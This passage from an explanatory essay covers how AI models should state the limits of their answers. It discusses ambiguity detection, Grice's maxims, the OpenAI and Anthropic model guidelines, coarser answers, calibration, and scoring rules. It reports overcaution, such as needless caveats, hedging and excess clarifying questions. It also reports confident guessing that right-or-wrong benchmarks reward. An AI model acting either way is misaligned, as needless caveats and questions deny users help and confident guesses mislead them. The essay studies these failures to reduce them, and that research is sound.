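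A language model also played a user who rewrote ambiguous questions after seeing each method's feedback. With ShaQ's feedback, the simulated user changed 5.5 words on average, and the entropy of the answers fell from about 0.375 to 0.337. With another method, which gave a single score for the whole question, the user changed 6.5 words and the entropy fell to 0.342. Knowing which phrase was the problem saved some editing but reduced the uncertainty in the answers only slightly more.

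In transcripts of simulated medical interviews, ShaQ flagged a patient's description of their phlegm, "pretty dark", and the doctor next asked whether it contained blood. The example is encouraging, but it is one of a few that Lee and colleagues chose to show.

ShaQ covers only part of what the cost rule needs. Its score reflects how much the answers differ but not how much harm a difference would do, so a difference about an antenna could score the same as one about a drug allergy. It also doesn't estimate p, because the generator's readings aren't a sample of what real users mean. And because it writes the readings of each phrase separately, in the paper's example of a man in a suit who walks into "the bank", it would combine a bank robber with a riverbank as readily as with a bank that holds money.

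A more basic gap is that ShaQ looks for ambiguous words, but many limits don't correspond to any word in the question. No phrase in "How do I get from the station to the hospital?" obviously refers to the day of the week. To find the Sunday limit, an assistant would have to check the bus timetable, or vary conditions that the question doesn't mention and see whether the answer changes. The number of combinations to try also grows quickly. Five conditions with three values each produce 243 combinations, not counting repeated answers.

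### Grice's maxims

The cost rule resembles the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation. He argued in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) that listeners expect speakers to follow certain maxims. Under the maxim of quantity, speakers give as much information as the exchange requires and no more. Under the maxim of quality, they don't say what they believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for.

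One of Grice's examples is similar to the bus example. A driver is out of petrol, and a passer-by says that there is a garage round the corner. The driver expects the passer-by to mention anything important to someone without petrol, and so will infer that, as far as the passer-by knows, the garage may be open and have petrol to sell. If the passer-by knows that the garage is closed, the statement is still true, but it misleads the driver.

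The two halves of the maxim of quantity match the two sides of the rule. The expected loss p·r·L is a reason to say more, and c is a reason to say less. Grice didn't offer a way to measure how much information an exchange requires, but the rule does, though only if someone can quantify the losses.

The second half of the maxim also helps explain why needless caveats mislead. A listener who expects no unnecessary information will look for the point of whatever they hear. "Take the 12, which has working brakes" would make most visitors wonder about the other buses. Similarly, a routine "unless you are pregnant" could alarm a pregnant reader even when there is no particular risk, which adds to f, the chance of a false alarm.

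Quality doesn't fit the rule as neatly. If a drug trial included only men, an assistant has no direct evidence that the drug works in women. When a man asks about the drug for himself, p is close to zero, so under the rule the limit isn't worth mentioning. But if the assistant writes "The drug lowers blood pressure", it still claims more than its evidence supports, and the man may forward the answer to his sister.

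The conflict is smaller if p covers everyone likely to rely on the answer, including people the asker shows it to. It is smaller still if the assistant makes its claim only about the asker, as in "It should lower your blood pressure." That wording adds no caveat or reading time, and it doesn't imply that the claim applies to the asker's sister.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) contains something close to the cost rule. Under it, the assistant should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking the user. Unless the task is too unclear or a mistake would be too serious, the assistant should usually attempt an answer and mention what information would improve it.

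In one example, a user asks for popular colleges in Rochester. The assistant should list those in Rochester, New York, and invite the user to say if they meant another Rochester. Asking "New York or Minnesota?" first counts as a violation. In another example, a user asks who is on the roster of "the giants". Here the assistant should ask whether they mean the baseball team in San Francisco, the American football team in New York or the Japanese baseball team, though it may skip the question if its memory shows that the user supports San Francisco.

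The rule can explain the difference. A wrong guess would do little harm in either case, since each answer names its city or team and the user will notice a mismatch. But most people who ask about colleges in Rochester probably mean the larger city, while a guess among three well-known teams could easily be wrong. Knowing the user's favourite team lowers p, just as knowing that the appointment is on a weekday does in the bus example.

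The Spec also has an example of a caveat placed inside code. A developer asks for a Python function translated into JavaScript and wants only valid code in reply. The approved answer begins with a comment stating that the code runs in Node.js, one of the environments for JavaScript. The computer ignores the comment, but a developer who planned to run the code in a web browser will see it.

Another section of the October 2025 Spec gives a rule of thumb that the assistant should express uncertainty whenever doing so "would (or should) influence the user's behavior", taking into account how uncertain it is and how much harm a wrong answer could do. These three factors are roughly r, p and L. The section treats outdated knowledge and unclear requests as kinds of uncertainty alongside gaps in what the model knows, so it partly merges scope with confidence. In one example, the assistant violates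 the Spec by giving Paraguay's "current" population from the 2022 census. In the approved answer, it looks up a newer estimate and gives its date.

OpenAI also ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. It added that the assistant should respond to this ranking by trying to become more certain, through reasoning or using tools, and not by ceasing to express uncertainty.

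This ranking seems right for "probably", which makes a correct answer less useful, but it has no clear place for a scope signal. "Take the 12, except on Sundays" is a confident right answer for everybody. A reader who treats any qualification as a hedge would rank it below "Take the 12", which is a confident wrong answer on Sundays. Even for real hedges, the ranking gives only an order, so an assistant can't use it to decide whether an 85% chance of the best outcome is worth a 15% chance of the worst. That depends on how much worse the worst outcome is.

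The ranking reflects OpenAI's position in October 2025, and the company has revised the Spec since. In August 2026 it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to the OpenAI release notes. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a larger revision, organized around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that one of these, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about what the model is unsure of. A new subsection explains how the model should use earlier conversations and memories to understand what a user wants.

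The revision also dropped most of the detailed style rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new texts and finds them similar in philosophy and in practice. Both versions describe the behaviour OpenAI is aiming for, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well OpenAI's models follow the Spec.

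Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement than on worked examples. It asks Claude to be calibrated about its own confidence and to share relevant information by default, though Claude can leave out information that isn't useful enough to include. It also lists needless caveats among the familiar failures of an overcautious assistant. These provisions give reasons both for stating a limit and for omitting it, but leave Claude to decide how to balance them.

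Askell and Carlsmith reject help that is "watered-down, hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt", and write that being unhelpful is never automatically safe. They want an assistant to be like a friend with a doctor's or lawyer's knowledge, who speaks frankly and gives "real information based on our specific situation". The friend can leave out most caveats because they already know whether you have diabetes, which country you live in and what day you're travelling. An assistant that doesn't know these things can be just as frank, but it first has to ask about them or say which one its answer depends on.

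## Giving a coarser answer instead of a hedged one

A language model asked 20 times when Albert Einstein was born might reply 14 March 1879, 10 March 1879, 2 May 1879 and so on, with different days and months but always the same year. An assistant built on this model could pick one of the dates and add "probably", or say that it doesn't know. It could also answer "1879", the part that all the replies share.

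In *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, Ellinger and Groh (2026) use Einstein's birth date to argue for giving a coarser answer instead of a hedged one. They point out that "probably March 10, 1879" doesn't show whether the doubt is about the day, the month or the year. A reader who gets "1879" can rely on all of it.

### Coarser claims and conditions

A coarser claim rules out fewer possibilities. "Einstein was born in 1879" leaves 365 possible days instead of one, but it applies to every reader without exception. A condition such as "not on Sundays" limits the cases a claim covers without making the claim less precise. An assistant should state a condition when it knows where its answer stops holding, and give a coarser answer when it doesn't know the details well enough to give them to any reader.

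An assistant can either state a limit or give a coarser answer when the uncertain detail depends on a condition. Isaac Newton was born on 25 December 1642 by the Julian calendar, which England used at the time, and on 4 January 1643 by today's Gregorian calendar. An assistant can name the calendar, so that the reader doesn't assume the date holds by the other one, or it can answer "in the winter of 1642–43", which is right by both. Not every coarser answer is right by both, since "1642" is still wrong by the Gregorian calendar.

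If the assistant knows both dates, it should usually name the calendar. Someone who reads "the winter of 1642–43" doesn't learn from it that there are two calendars, and may be puzzled later to find different dates in two biographies.

### Giving credit for the year

Most tests of factual knowledge discourage coarse answers because they compare each reply with reference answers at a single level of detail. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) proposed GRANOLA, a scoring method that uses a list of answers ordered from finest to coarsest. For the headquarters of the Guildhall School of Music and Drama, the list could run from the Barbican Centre to London to the UK. A reply is accurate if it matches any entry. It also gets an informativeness score of exp(−λ(i − 1)), where i is the matching entry's position on the list and λ sets how quickly credit falls, so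 the finest answer scores 1.

They also tested DRAG, which produces coarser answers by sampling several replies and then asking a model what the replies have in common. ChatGPT's answers for the birth date of the economist Mark Bils included 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. All three were wrong, as he was born on 1 December 1958, but "1958" would have been right.

Yona and colleagues tried this on 12,452 questions with two versions of PaLM 2, a Google model of the time. Under normal use, accepting coarser answers raised measured accuracy by only about 5 percentage points, because the models seldom gave any. With DRAG, accepting them raised accuracy by nearly 20 points. For the medium-sized model, DRAG and prompts that allowed "I don't know" both cut wrong answers from 50% to between 35% and 37%. But DRAG abstained on only about 7% of questions, while one of those prompts could lead the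 model to abstain on 20%.

As the people and things asked about became more obscure, accuracy fell steeply under the usual scoring but levelled off when coarser answers also counted as correct. Yona and colleagues conclude that the models knew something about these obscure subjects but not the details. They acknowledge that some of the coarse answers could be guesses, because a model can guess "Russia" from a Russian-sounding name.

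### Models that detect an unfamiliar name and answer anyway

A model may give a full date because it can't detect that it lacks information about the day. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco, 2026) presents evidence that something else also contributes. The study used Pythia, a family of older open models whose training text is public, so the researchers could check which names appeared in that text.

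Researchers took facts about real people, companies and products, such as the birthplace of the Australian cyclist Allan Peiper, and replaced the names with similar invented ones. A typical real name appeared between 112 and 1,989 times in the main training text, depending on the type of fact, and a typical invented one at most twice. They then trained a simple classifier to distinguish real names from invented ones using the model's internal activity as it finished reading the name. For models with more than 2 billion parameters, the classifier's AUROC was above 0.9. In two of the models, a second classifier could predict, just before the answer began, whether it would be specific ("Victoria") or general ("his hometown").

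The models hardly ever used the first kind of information to choose between the two kinds of answer. They overwhelmingly gave specific answers even about invented people, for whom no specific answer could be right. Srinivas and colleagues call the missing step a "Gricean retreat", because a cooperative speaker would fall back on a safer answer.

The first word each model generated might have restricted how it could finish the answer. To test this, the researchers measured the probability each model assigned to prewritten endings. The larger models still assigned a higher probability to a false specific ending than to a true general one, while the smaller models did the opposite.

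This result may not carry over to current assistants. The Pythia models were trained only to continue text, not to answer questions, and text that begins "Allan Peiper was born in" nearly always continues with a place name rather than "a region in his country". A model could also recognize Peiper's name from reading about his races hundreds of times without having seen where he was born. Still, the finding suggests that a developer could train a model to retreat to a coarser answer without first teaching it which names it knows.

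### Training a model to stop at the year

Ellinger and Groh trained four open models to choose the level of detail themselves. Their questions were about the dates and places of birth and death of 1,640 prominent people. For each model, they built the training data as follows:

1. They sampled 20 answers to each question.
2. Software converted each answer into a ladder of values: day, month, year, decade and century for dates, or city, region, country and continent for places.
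3. The finest value shared by at least 16 of the 20 answers became the target. If at least 16 answers were usable but no value had that much support, the target was "I don't know".
4. They rewrote the model's own answers to state the target, and fine-tuned the model on the result.

These steps don't check whether the target is true. Each model learns to give the answers it already produces consistently, so the targets differ between models. Gemma 4 31B, the largest, had 1,318 full dates among its targets. LFM2.5-1.2B, the smallest, had 89, along with 728 answers that gave only a century.

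They added a few questions from GRANOLA to teach the habit more generally. For these questions, the dataset supplied correct answers at several levels of detail. The target was the most detailed answer that the model rated as more probable than 20 wrong alternatives, provided that every coarser answer also passed this test.

A control experiment suggests that the shared values produced the improvement. After training on single answers of its own, rewritten in the same style but with the original detail, LFM did slightly worse than before.

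### Scoring a date

Ellinger and Groh score a correct answer by how much uncertainty it removes:

G(ℓ) = log(Ω₀ / Ω(ℓ)) / log(Ω₀ / Ω*).

For dates, the starting uncertainty Ω₀ is set at 1,000 years. Ω(ℓ) is the span that remains after an answer at level ℓ, and Ω* is the finest span, one day (1/365 of a year). "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −1 however coarse it is.

"1879" leaves a span of one year, so it scores log(1,000) / log(365,000) = 6.91 / 12.81 = 0.54. The possible answers about Einstein score as follows:

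| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| 14 March 1879 | 1.00 |
| March 1879 | 0.73 |
| 1879 | 0.54 |
| The 1870s | 0.36 |
| The nineteenth century | 0.18 |
| I don't know | 0 |
| 10 March 1879 | −1.00 |

If a model is certain of the year and has a chance p of getting the day right, giving the full date scores p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average. That beats the 0.54 for giving only the year when p is above 77%. At 60%, the full date would score only 0.20, so the model should stop at the year. A very coarse answer, such as "the nineteenth century", scores so little when correct that it beats "I don't know" only if the model is at least 85% sure of it.

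### Gains by model

The next table gives average scores, multiplied by 100, on people whom the models had not seen in training. "Best fixed level" means coarsening every answer to the same level of detail, such as the year. Ellinger and Groh chose the level that scored best on the test itself, so the comparison is demanding.

| Model and question | Untrained | Best fixed level | DRAG | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
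| LFM2.5-1.2B, dates | −73.5 | 3.4 | −35.8 | 3.5 |
| LFM2.5-1.2B, places | −34.1 | −7.8 | −34.7 | 9.5 |
| Ministral 3 3B, dates | −23.8 | 15.0 | −32.6 | 29.6 |
| Ministral 3 3B, places | −12.0 | −4.0 | 16.6 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, dates | 20.0 | 29.3 | 36.1 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, places | −19.3 | −7.8 | 18.0 | 12.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B, dates | −2.6 | 29.9 | 20.0 | 15.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B, places | 19.2 | 19.2 | 19.7 | 16.5 |

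Training raised the scores for dates in all four models, and for places in all but Gemma. These gains depend on the penalty for wrong answers. If errors scored 0 instead of −1, training would have lowered every model's score for places.

Fixed levels did surprisingly well. Cutting Ministral's dates to the year raised the share of correct answers from 38% to 75% without training. The three smaller trained models scored higher than the best fixed level in all six comparisons, but only three of the differences were clearly larger than chance would explain (Ministral on dates, and LFM and Qwen on places). Gemma did significantly worse than the fixed level on dates. For Gemma's places, the best method was prompting the model to give as much detail as it was confident of, which scored 33.0.

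A fixed level of detail also discards specifics that the model would get right. The trained Ministral still correctly gave Judy Garland's full birth date, 10 June 1922, which had appeared in 19 of its 20 samples. And a fixed level requires a ladder of coarser and finer answers, which most questions don't have.

### New types of question

Ellinger and Groh tested whether the behavior carried over to questions about authors, spouses, owners and record labels, none of which had appeared in training. A language model judged the answers, ranking correct answers above abstentions, abstentions above wrong answers, and the more specific of two correct answers higher.

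| Model | Correct before training | Correct after training | Trained answer better | Original answer better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 6.8% | 38.3% | 45.8% | 3.8% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 11.6% | 36.3% | 31.8% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.3% | 52.8% | 39.4% | 12.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 25.4% | 36.2% | 14.1% | 46.6% |

LFM originally named Jean Racine as the author of the *Henriade*, which Voltaire wrote. After training, it credited "a French author", which is correct.

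Gemma gave more correct answers after training, but its original answers were still better more often than its new ones. It abstained on about half of these questions before training and almost never afterward. In 916 of the 1,103 cases where the original answer was better, the trained model gave a wrong answer where the original had abstained.

On these questions and two other sets, all four models were more likely to give a coarser answer than before when their original confidence had been low, so they had not simply become vaguer about everything. The strength of this link varied widely: by the judge's ratings, the odds of a coarser answer were 11 times as high at low confidence for Qwen on the new question types, but only 1.3 times as high for LFM on a set of hard trivia questions.

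### A limit on the error rate

A developer can't tell from the 16-of-20 rule how often the resulting answers will be wrong. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) describes a method that puts a limit on the error rate. The method samples 100 answers to a question, groups those that mean the same thing, and starts a set with the largest group. It then adds the groups closest in meaning, one after another, until the set contains a chosen number of samples, λ. Finally, a language model writes one claim that fits every answer in the set and, ideally, none of the others.

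The method adds the closest groups first because the set has to be easy to describe. If the most common answer about the date of Brexit is 2020, the method adds 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 came up more often than 2019. "Around the end of the 2010s" describes 2019 and 2020 well, but no natural phrase covers 2016 and 2020 while excluding the years between.

For the birthplace of the singer Pepi Litman, the model's most common answer was Kiev, which was wrong. With a higher λ, the answer became "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine", which was also wrong. At a still higher λ, the answer no longer included "central or eastern" and was correct.

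To choose λ, the developer tries different values on calibration questions with known answers. The guarantee is

P(R(λ) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − α,

where R(λ) is the error rate on new questions, ε is the highest error rate the developer will accept, and α is the risk that the calibration questions happen to be misleading.

Say a developer has 1,000 calibration questions and wants an error rate of at most 30%, with α = 5%. At λ = 60, 25% of the answers are wrong. If the true error rate were above 30%, the chance of a result this good would be at most exp(−2 × 1,000 × 0.05²) = 0.7%, so λ = 60 passes. At λ = 50, 28% are wrong. The same formula gives exp(−2 × 1,000 × 0.02²) = 45%, so this value fails. (The actual method uses a tighter formula, and a developer who tests many values has to allow for that too.)

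The guarantee assumes that the calibration questions and the new ones are independent draws from the same source. The experiments met this assumption because Jiang and colleagues randomly split each dataset into a calibration half and a test half. It would fail if a developer calibrated the system on trivia and then released it to people with tax questions.

The guarantee also covers only the average error rate, so it can hide a much higher rate on one subject, just as "90% sure" hid the risk to the northern gardeners.

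### What the accuracy costs

Jiang and colleagues tested the method with Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on two sets of questions. On both, accuracy rose steadily as λ increased and stayed within the guaranteed limits. On SimpleQA, a set of questions chosen because GPT-4 found them hard, the small model's rewritten answers eventually scored higher than the much larger GPT-4o's 38.2%. But GPT-4o's answers had to be exact, while the rewritten ones only had to be consistent with the truth.

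The error limits tested on SimpleQA were also loose. The strictest allowed an error rate of 55%, so the developer could promise only that 45% of answers would be right. Even if valid, that guarantee is too weak for most uses.

The answers became less detailed as they became more accurate. Jiang and colleagues measured how hard each claim would be to predict from what the reader already knew, and this fell steadily as λ rose. Abstaining whenever confidence was low did much worse on SimpleQA, because the model's confidence was seldom high. Simply telling the model to be less specific also worked poorly, because it tended to jump straight to words like "someone" or "something".

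Their opening example is a question about the largest city in the United States. A model unsure whether the answer is Los Angeles could say "a coastal city". New York is the largest by population and Sitka, in Alaska, by area. Both are on the coast, so the vague answer is right under either definition but unhelpful. The assistant should state the condition for each answer: "New York by population, Sitka by area."

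### When every sample repeats the same mistake

The chemist Harold Urey was born on 29 April 1893, but all 20 of Gemma's samples gave the year as 1898. Before training, Gemma answered "January 29, 1898", and afterwards it answered "1898". The new answer may look more careful than the old one, but the year is still wrong.

Mistakes like this were probably common. At the 16-of-20 threshold, Gemma's targets for dates would have averaged about 80 points if they had all been true, judging by their mix of days, months and years. On the questions set aside for development, they averaged 26. With a penalty of 100 points for each error, that implies roughly three in ten were false. This may help explain why Gemma gained less than the smaller models. Its answers agreed with one another more often, so the rule coarsened them less.

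A stricter threshold helps only a little. When Ellinger and Groh required all 20 samples to agree, the average score of Gemma's date targets rose to 36.

Conformal calibration counts such mistakes, because it compares answers with the truth, but it can't repair them. If all 100 samples give 1898 as Urey's birth year, there is no other group to add, and the method returns 1898 at every value of λ. The developer then has to make the answers to other questions vaguer to stay under the limit on errors, and there may be no value of λ that achieves this. Correcting the birth year takes a source outside the model, such as a biography.

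### When the answer is true but useless

Any answer becomes true if it is vague enough. Yona and colleagues give the example of answering "Earth" when asked where someone was born. A rewriting model trained by Jiang and colleagues sensibly reduced the date in "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994" to the year at a medium level of caution. At a higher level, it wrote that Díaz was born on a day that is "not a typical or common birthdate".

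Ellinger and Groh's own comparison rule has this weakness, because it gives so much weight to avoiding errors that uninformative answers can win. When they compared the models' answers with fixed replies that are always true, such as "was written by an author", the fixed replies won more often than they lost against every model, trained or not. Against the trained Gemma, the fixed replies won 64% of the time and lost 32%.

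Égré, Spector and colleagues (2020), in *On the Optimality of Vagueness*, analyse the problem using Grice's maxims of quality and quantity. "There were between 2 and 97 guests" is safe enough to satisfy quality but too uninformative to satisfy quantity. They argue that vague words can do better than either a wide range or a narrow one.

In their main example, a guest at a party is certain that there were between 40 and 100 people, thinks 70 is the most likely number, and sees an 80% chance that the number was between 60 and 80. "Between 40 and 100" is certain to be true but leaves out the guest's best guess. "Between 60 and 80" is more informative but has a 20% chance of being false. "Around 70" conveys the best guess without ruling out a number like 85.

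Égré and colleagues explain this by assuming the listener is unsure how wide a range "around" covers. Suppose the listener thinks it equally likely that "around 70" means within 5, within 10 or within 20, and had no prior idea of the number. A crowd of 72 fits all three readings, 78 fits two and 85 fits only one. The listener should therefore consider 72 three times as likely as 85, whereas a listener told "between 50 and 90" should consider them equally likely.

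A fixed ladder of dates can't express a narrow range that crosses a decade or century boundary. If half of a model's samples are 1899 and half are 1901, they share neither a decade nor a century, so the target under the 16-of-20 rule is "I don't know". Yet the samples are only two years apart, and "around 1900" would give the reader nearly all the information in them.

How much detail an answer should give up also depends on how often the model is wrong. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, applied coarsening to long answers such as biographies. Their system splits an answer into single claims, has the model rate its confidence in each, and replaces the doubtful ones with the most specific version that passes a confidence threshold. They measured the information in a claim by how much it narrows the possibilities. In the database they used, about 20,000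 of 12 million people were born in London, so "born in London" scores 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, while "born in England" scores 0.28. When both methods kept the same amount of information, coarsening the doubtful claims left fewer errors than deleting them.

Goren and colleagues also had language models judge which of two answers would be more useful to the person asking. The models preferred the coarser answer in 58 of 100 pairs and the original in 21, and judged the rest to be ties. But in the 20 pairs written by GPT-5.2, the strongest model in the test, they preferred the coarser answer only 3 times and the original 12 times. In many of those 12 pairs, both versions were about equally accurate, so the coarser one left out detail with little or no gain in accuracy. The sample is small, but it suggests that developers of strong models should coarsen answers sparingly.

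No measure of information can replace knowing what the answer is for. By Ellinger and Groh's formula, "the nineteenth century" scores 0.18 for Einstein's birth date, but it adds almost nothing for a reader who knows that he published his theory of relativity in 1905. "1879" would let that reader work out roughly how old he was at the time. Someone planning a party for Einstein's birthday needs the day, so a better answer for them would be "1879, but I'm not sure of the day", so they know what they still have to look up.

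## Scores and rewards that count a stated limit

Most tests mark each answer right or wrong, so few would give a model credit for adding "but I'm not sure of the day" to Einstein's birth year. Developers use the marks to choose between models, and they often use similar marks as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce high-scoring outputs. If neither the tests nor the reward gives credit for a stated limit, training does little to teach a model to state one.

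### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

A test that marks answers only right or wrong encourages guessing. If a model doesn't know someone's birthday, a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing scores 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" scores nothing. Any guess with some chance of being right therefore scores better on average than "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues checked, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

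*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, gives an example from the SimpleQA questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong, but it still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

The usual remedy is to subtract points for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold that the tester chooses. If the model's answer has a chance p of being right, answering earns on average

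p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

The average score from answering is positive only when the model's confidence p is greater than the threshold t. A threshold of 50% corresponds to a penalty of 1 point, 75% to 3 points and 90% to 9 points. The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 75% as 2. On average, a model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points by answering when the threshold is 75% but loses 1 point when it is 90%.

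Penalizing errors is an old idea. Kalai and colleagues propose an "open rubric", which states the penalty in the question so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. To see what behavior an open rubric would encourage, they tried a simple check on four models. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The table shows average scores per question.

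| Model | Right-or-wrong score, no check | Right-or-wrong score, with check | Stated penalty of 1, no check | Stated penalty of 1, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check reduced errors in every model. A developer would have adopted it if the score included a stated penalty for errors, but not if it measured only accuracy. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by always replying "I don't know".

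The main weakness of an open rubric is that real users rarely state a threshold. A model could learn to abstain when a prompt mentions penalties and keep guessing when it doesn't.

### Why a penalty gives no credit for a condition

Suppose a test question is "What is the boiling point of water?" and the reference answer is 100 °C. One model replies "100 °C." Another replies "100 °C at sea level, and about 95 °C in Denver." Both replies earn 1 point, whatever the threshold. Stating the limit can't raise the score, and could lower it if a strict grader rejects an answer with two temperatures. The penalty doesn't encourage models to state the limit, because both can assign a very high probability to "100 °C" being the reference answer.

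Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their definition of an error, which depends only on the question and the reply. If a user asks about phones and means landlines, an answer about mobile phones misleads them, but it isn't an error under this definition. The researchers suggest extending the definition to include "hidden context", such as what the user meant.

The same penalty would work if the test specified who was asking. Suppose 80% of the askers live at sea level and 20% in Denver, and a reply is right only if it gives an asker the boiling point of water in their kitchen. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong reply loses 3 points, so "100 °C" earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, and "I don't know" earns 0. The reply with both temperatures earns 1, because every asker can find the right one.

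### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Developers often train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a term for confidence. Their model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and earns

R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The subtracted part is the Brier score. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, a wrong one at 90% loses 0.81, and a wrong one at 10% loses only 0.01.

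Under this reward, a model does best by giving its most likely answer and an honest confidence. For an answer with a chance p of being right, the best confidence to state is p, and the average reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p. Deliberately giving an answer that is sure to be wrong, with 0% confidence, therefore earns exactly 0.

Some measures of calibration lack this property. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with an even chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, so the trick would score higher.

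Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that came with paragraphs of evidence. They removed some of the necessary evidence from two-thirds of the questions so that training would include cases the model couldn't be sure about. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers. The "other datasets" are six sets of questions not used in training.

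| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with confidence term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The confidence term nearly eliminated the calibration error on the training task, with almost no loss of accuracy. On other datasets it halved the error to 21 percentage points, which is still large.

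*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) takes a simpler approach, with a fixed reward for "I don't know". It reports that a moderate reward can greatly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

Neither reward trains a model to state a limit. A model trained with the confidence term could still give gardeners in both regions the same 90% confidence about frost. The reward could be adapted so that the model states a confidence for each region and is scored on the figure for the asker's own region. The reward would then be 0.026 higher per question than with a single 90%, because the Brier score would be lower by that amount. That incentive is small, and the training data would have to include gardeners from both regions.

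### Training against a simulated listener

A reward can also depend on what the reply leads someone to do. In *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024), one model, the speaker, answered each of 10,000 trivia questions ten times, and a second model, the listener, decided whether to accept each reply. The researchers deleted the answer itself from each reply so that the listener would judge how sure the reply sounded rather than whether it agreed with the answer.

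The best outcomes were a right answer that the listener accepted and a wrong one that it rejected. Rejecting a right answer ranked lower, and accepting a wrong one ranked lowest. The researchers then trained the speaker to prefer replies with better outcomes.

They tested the result on people, using 100 questions and leaving out those whose answers the participants already knew. Of the remaining replies, 37 were right before training and 37 after. People accepted 31 of the right replies before training and 30 after. They accepted 32 of the 42 other replies before training and 17 of 41 after. The test had only five participants, and part of the gain probably came from the model declining to answer. In a larger automated test, the share of questions the model didn't answer rose from 0.8% to 25%.

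As an odd side effect of the training, the model answered December with 100% confidence and added "Duh" when asked for the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues report that, in related work from the same year, Band and colleagues taught a model to use confidence scores and then trained it by reinforcement learning against simulated users.

A model could learn about scope from simulated listeners if each had their own case. For example, one might be visiting the hospital on Tuesday and another on Sunday, when the number 12 bus doesn't run, and each would decide whether to take that bus.

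| Reply | Tuesday visitor | Sunday visitor |
|---|---|---|
| "Take the 12." | Takes it, rightly | Takes it, wrongly |
| "Possibly the 12." | Wrongly looks for another way | Rightly looks for another way |
| "Take the 12, except on Sundays." | Takes it, rightly | Rightly looks for another way |

Only the reply with the condition gets the best outcome from both visitors. The hedge discourages the Tuesday visitor, assuming that both visitors treat "possibly" as a reason to look elsewhere. Listener training is therefore the most direct of the three approaches for scope, since the reward separates a limit from a doubt without anyone labeling either.

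But the simulated visitors would have to behave like real ones. In the experiments on generics, language models interpreted research findings more broadly than laypeople did. A simulated visitor that did the same might ignore limits that people would heed, and the speaker would then learn to exaggerate those limits.

### Training a model to ask

*Clarify or Answer* (Cao, Wen and Wang, 2026) deals with questions about pictures. In one example, a driver in the left lane asks whether driving there is allowed, and the answer depends on the country. In the paper's system, a controller decides whether to ask a clarifying question or answer, a second part writes the question, and a third gives the final answer.

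Reinforcement learning trains only the part that writes the clarifying question. The controller learns from labelled examples, half of which need such a question. The researchers made the other half by adding the missing fact to each of 266 incomplete questions.

The controller results are mixed. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the largest of the three models tested, training increased requests for clarification from 38% to 83% of incomplete questions. But the published precision and recall imply that needless requests also rose, from 19% to 43% of complete questions. On a second dataset, the trained controller asked about 81% of the unclear questions and about 75% of the clear ones. It therefore barely distinguished between the two, although the paper describes this result as learning general patterns for when to ask.

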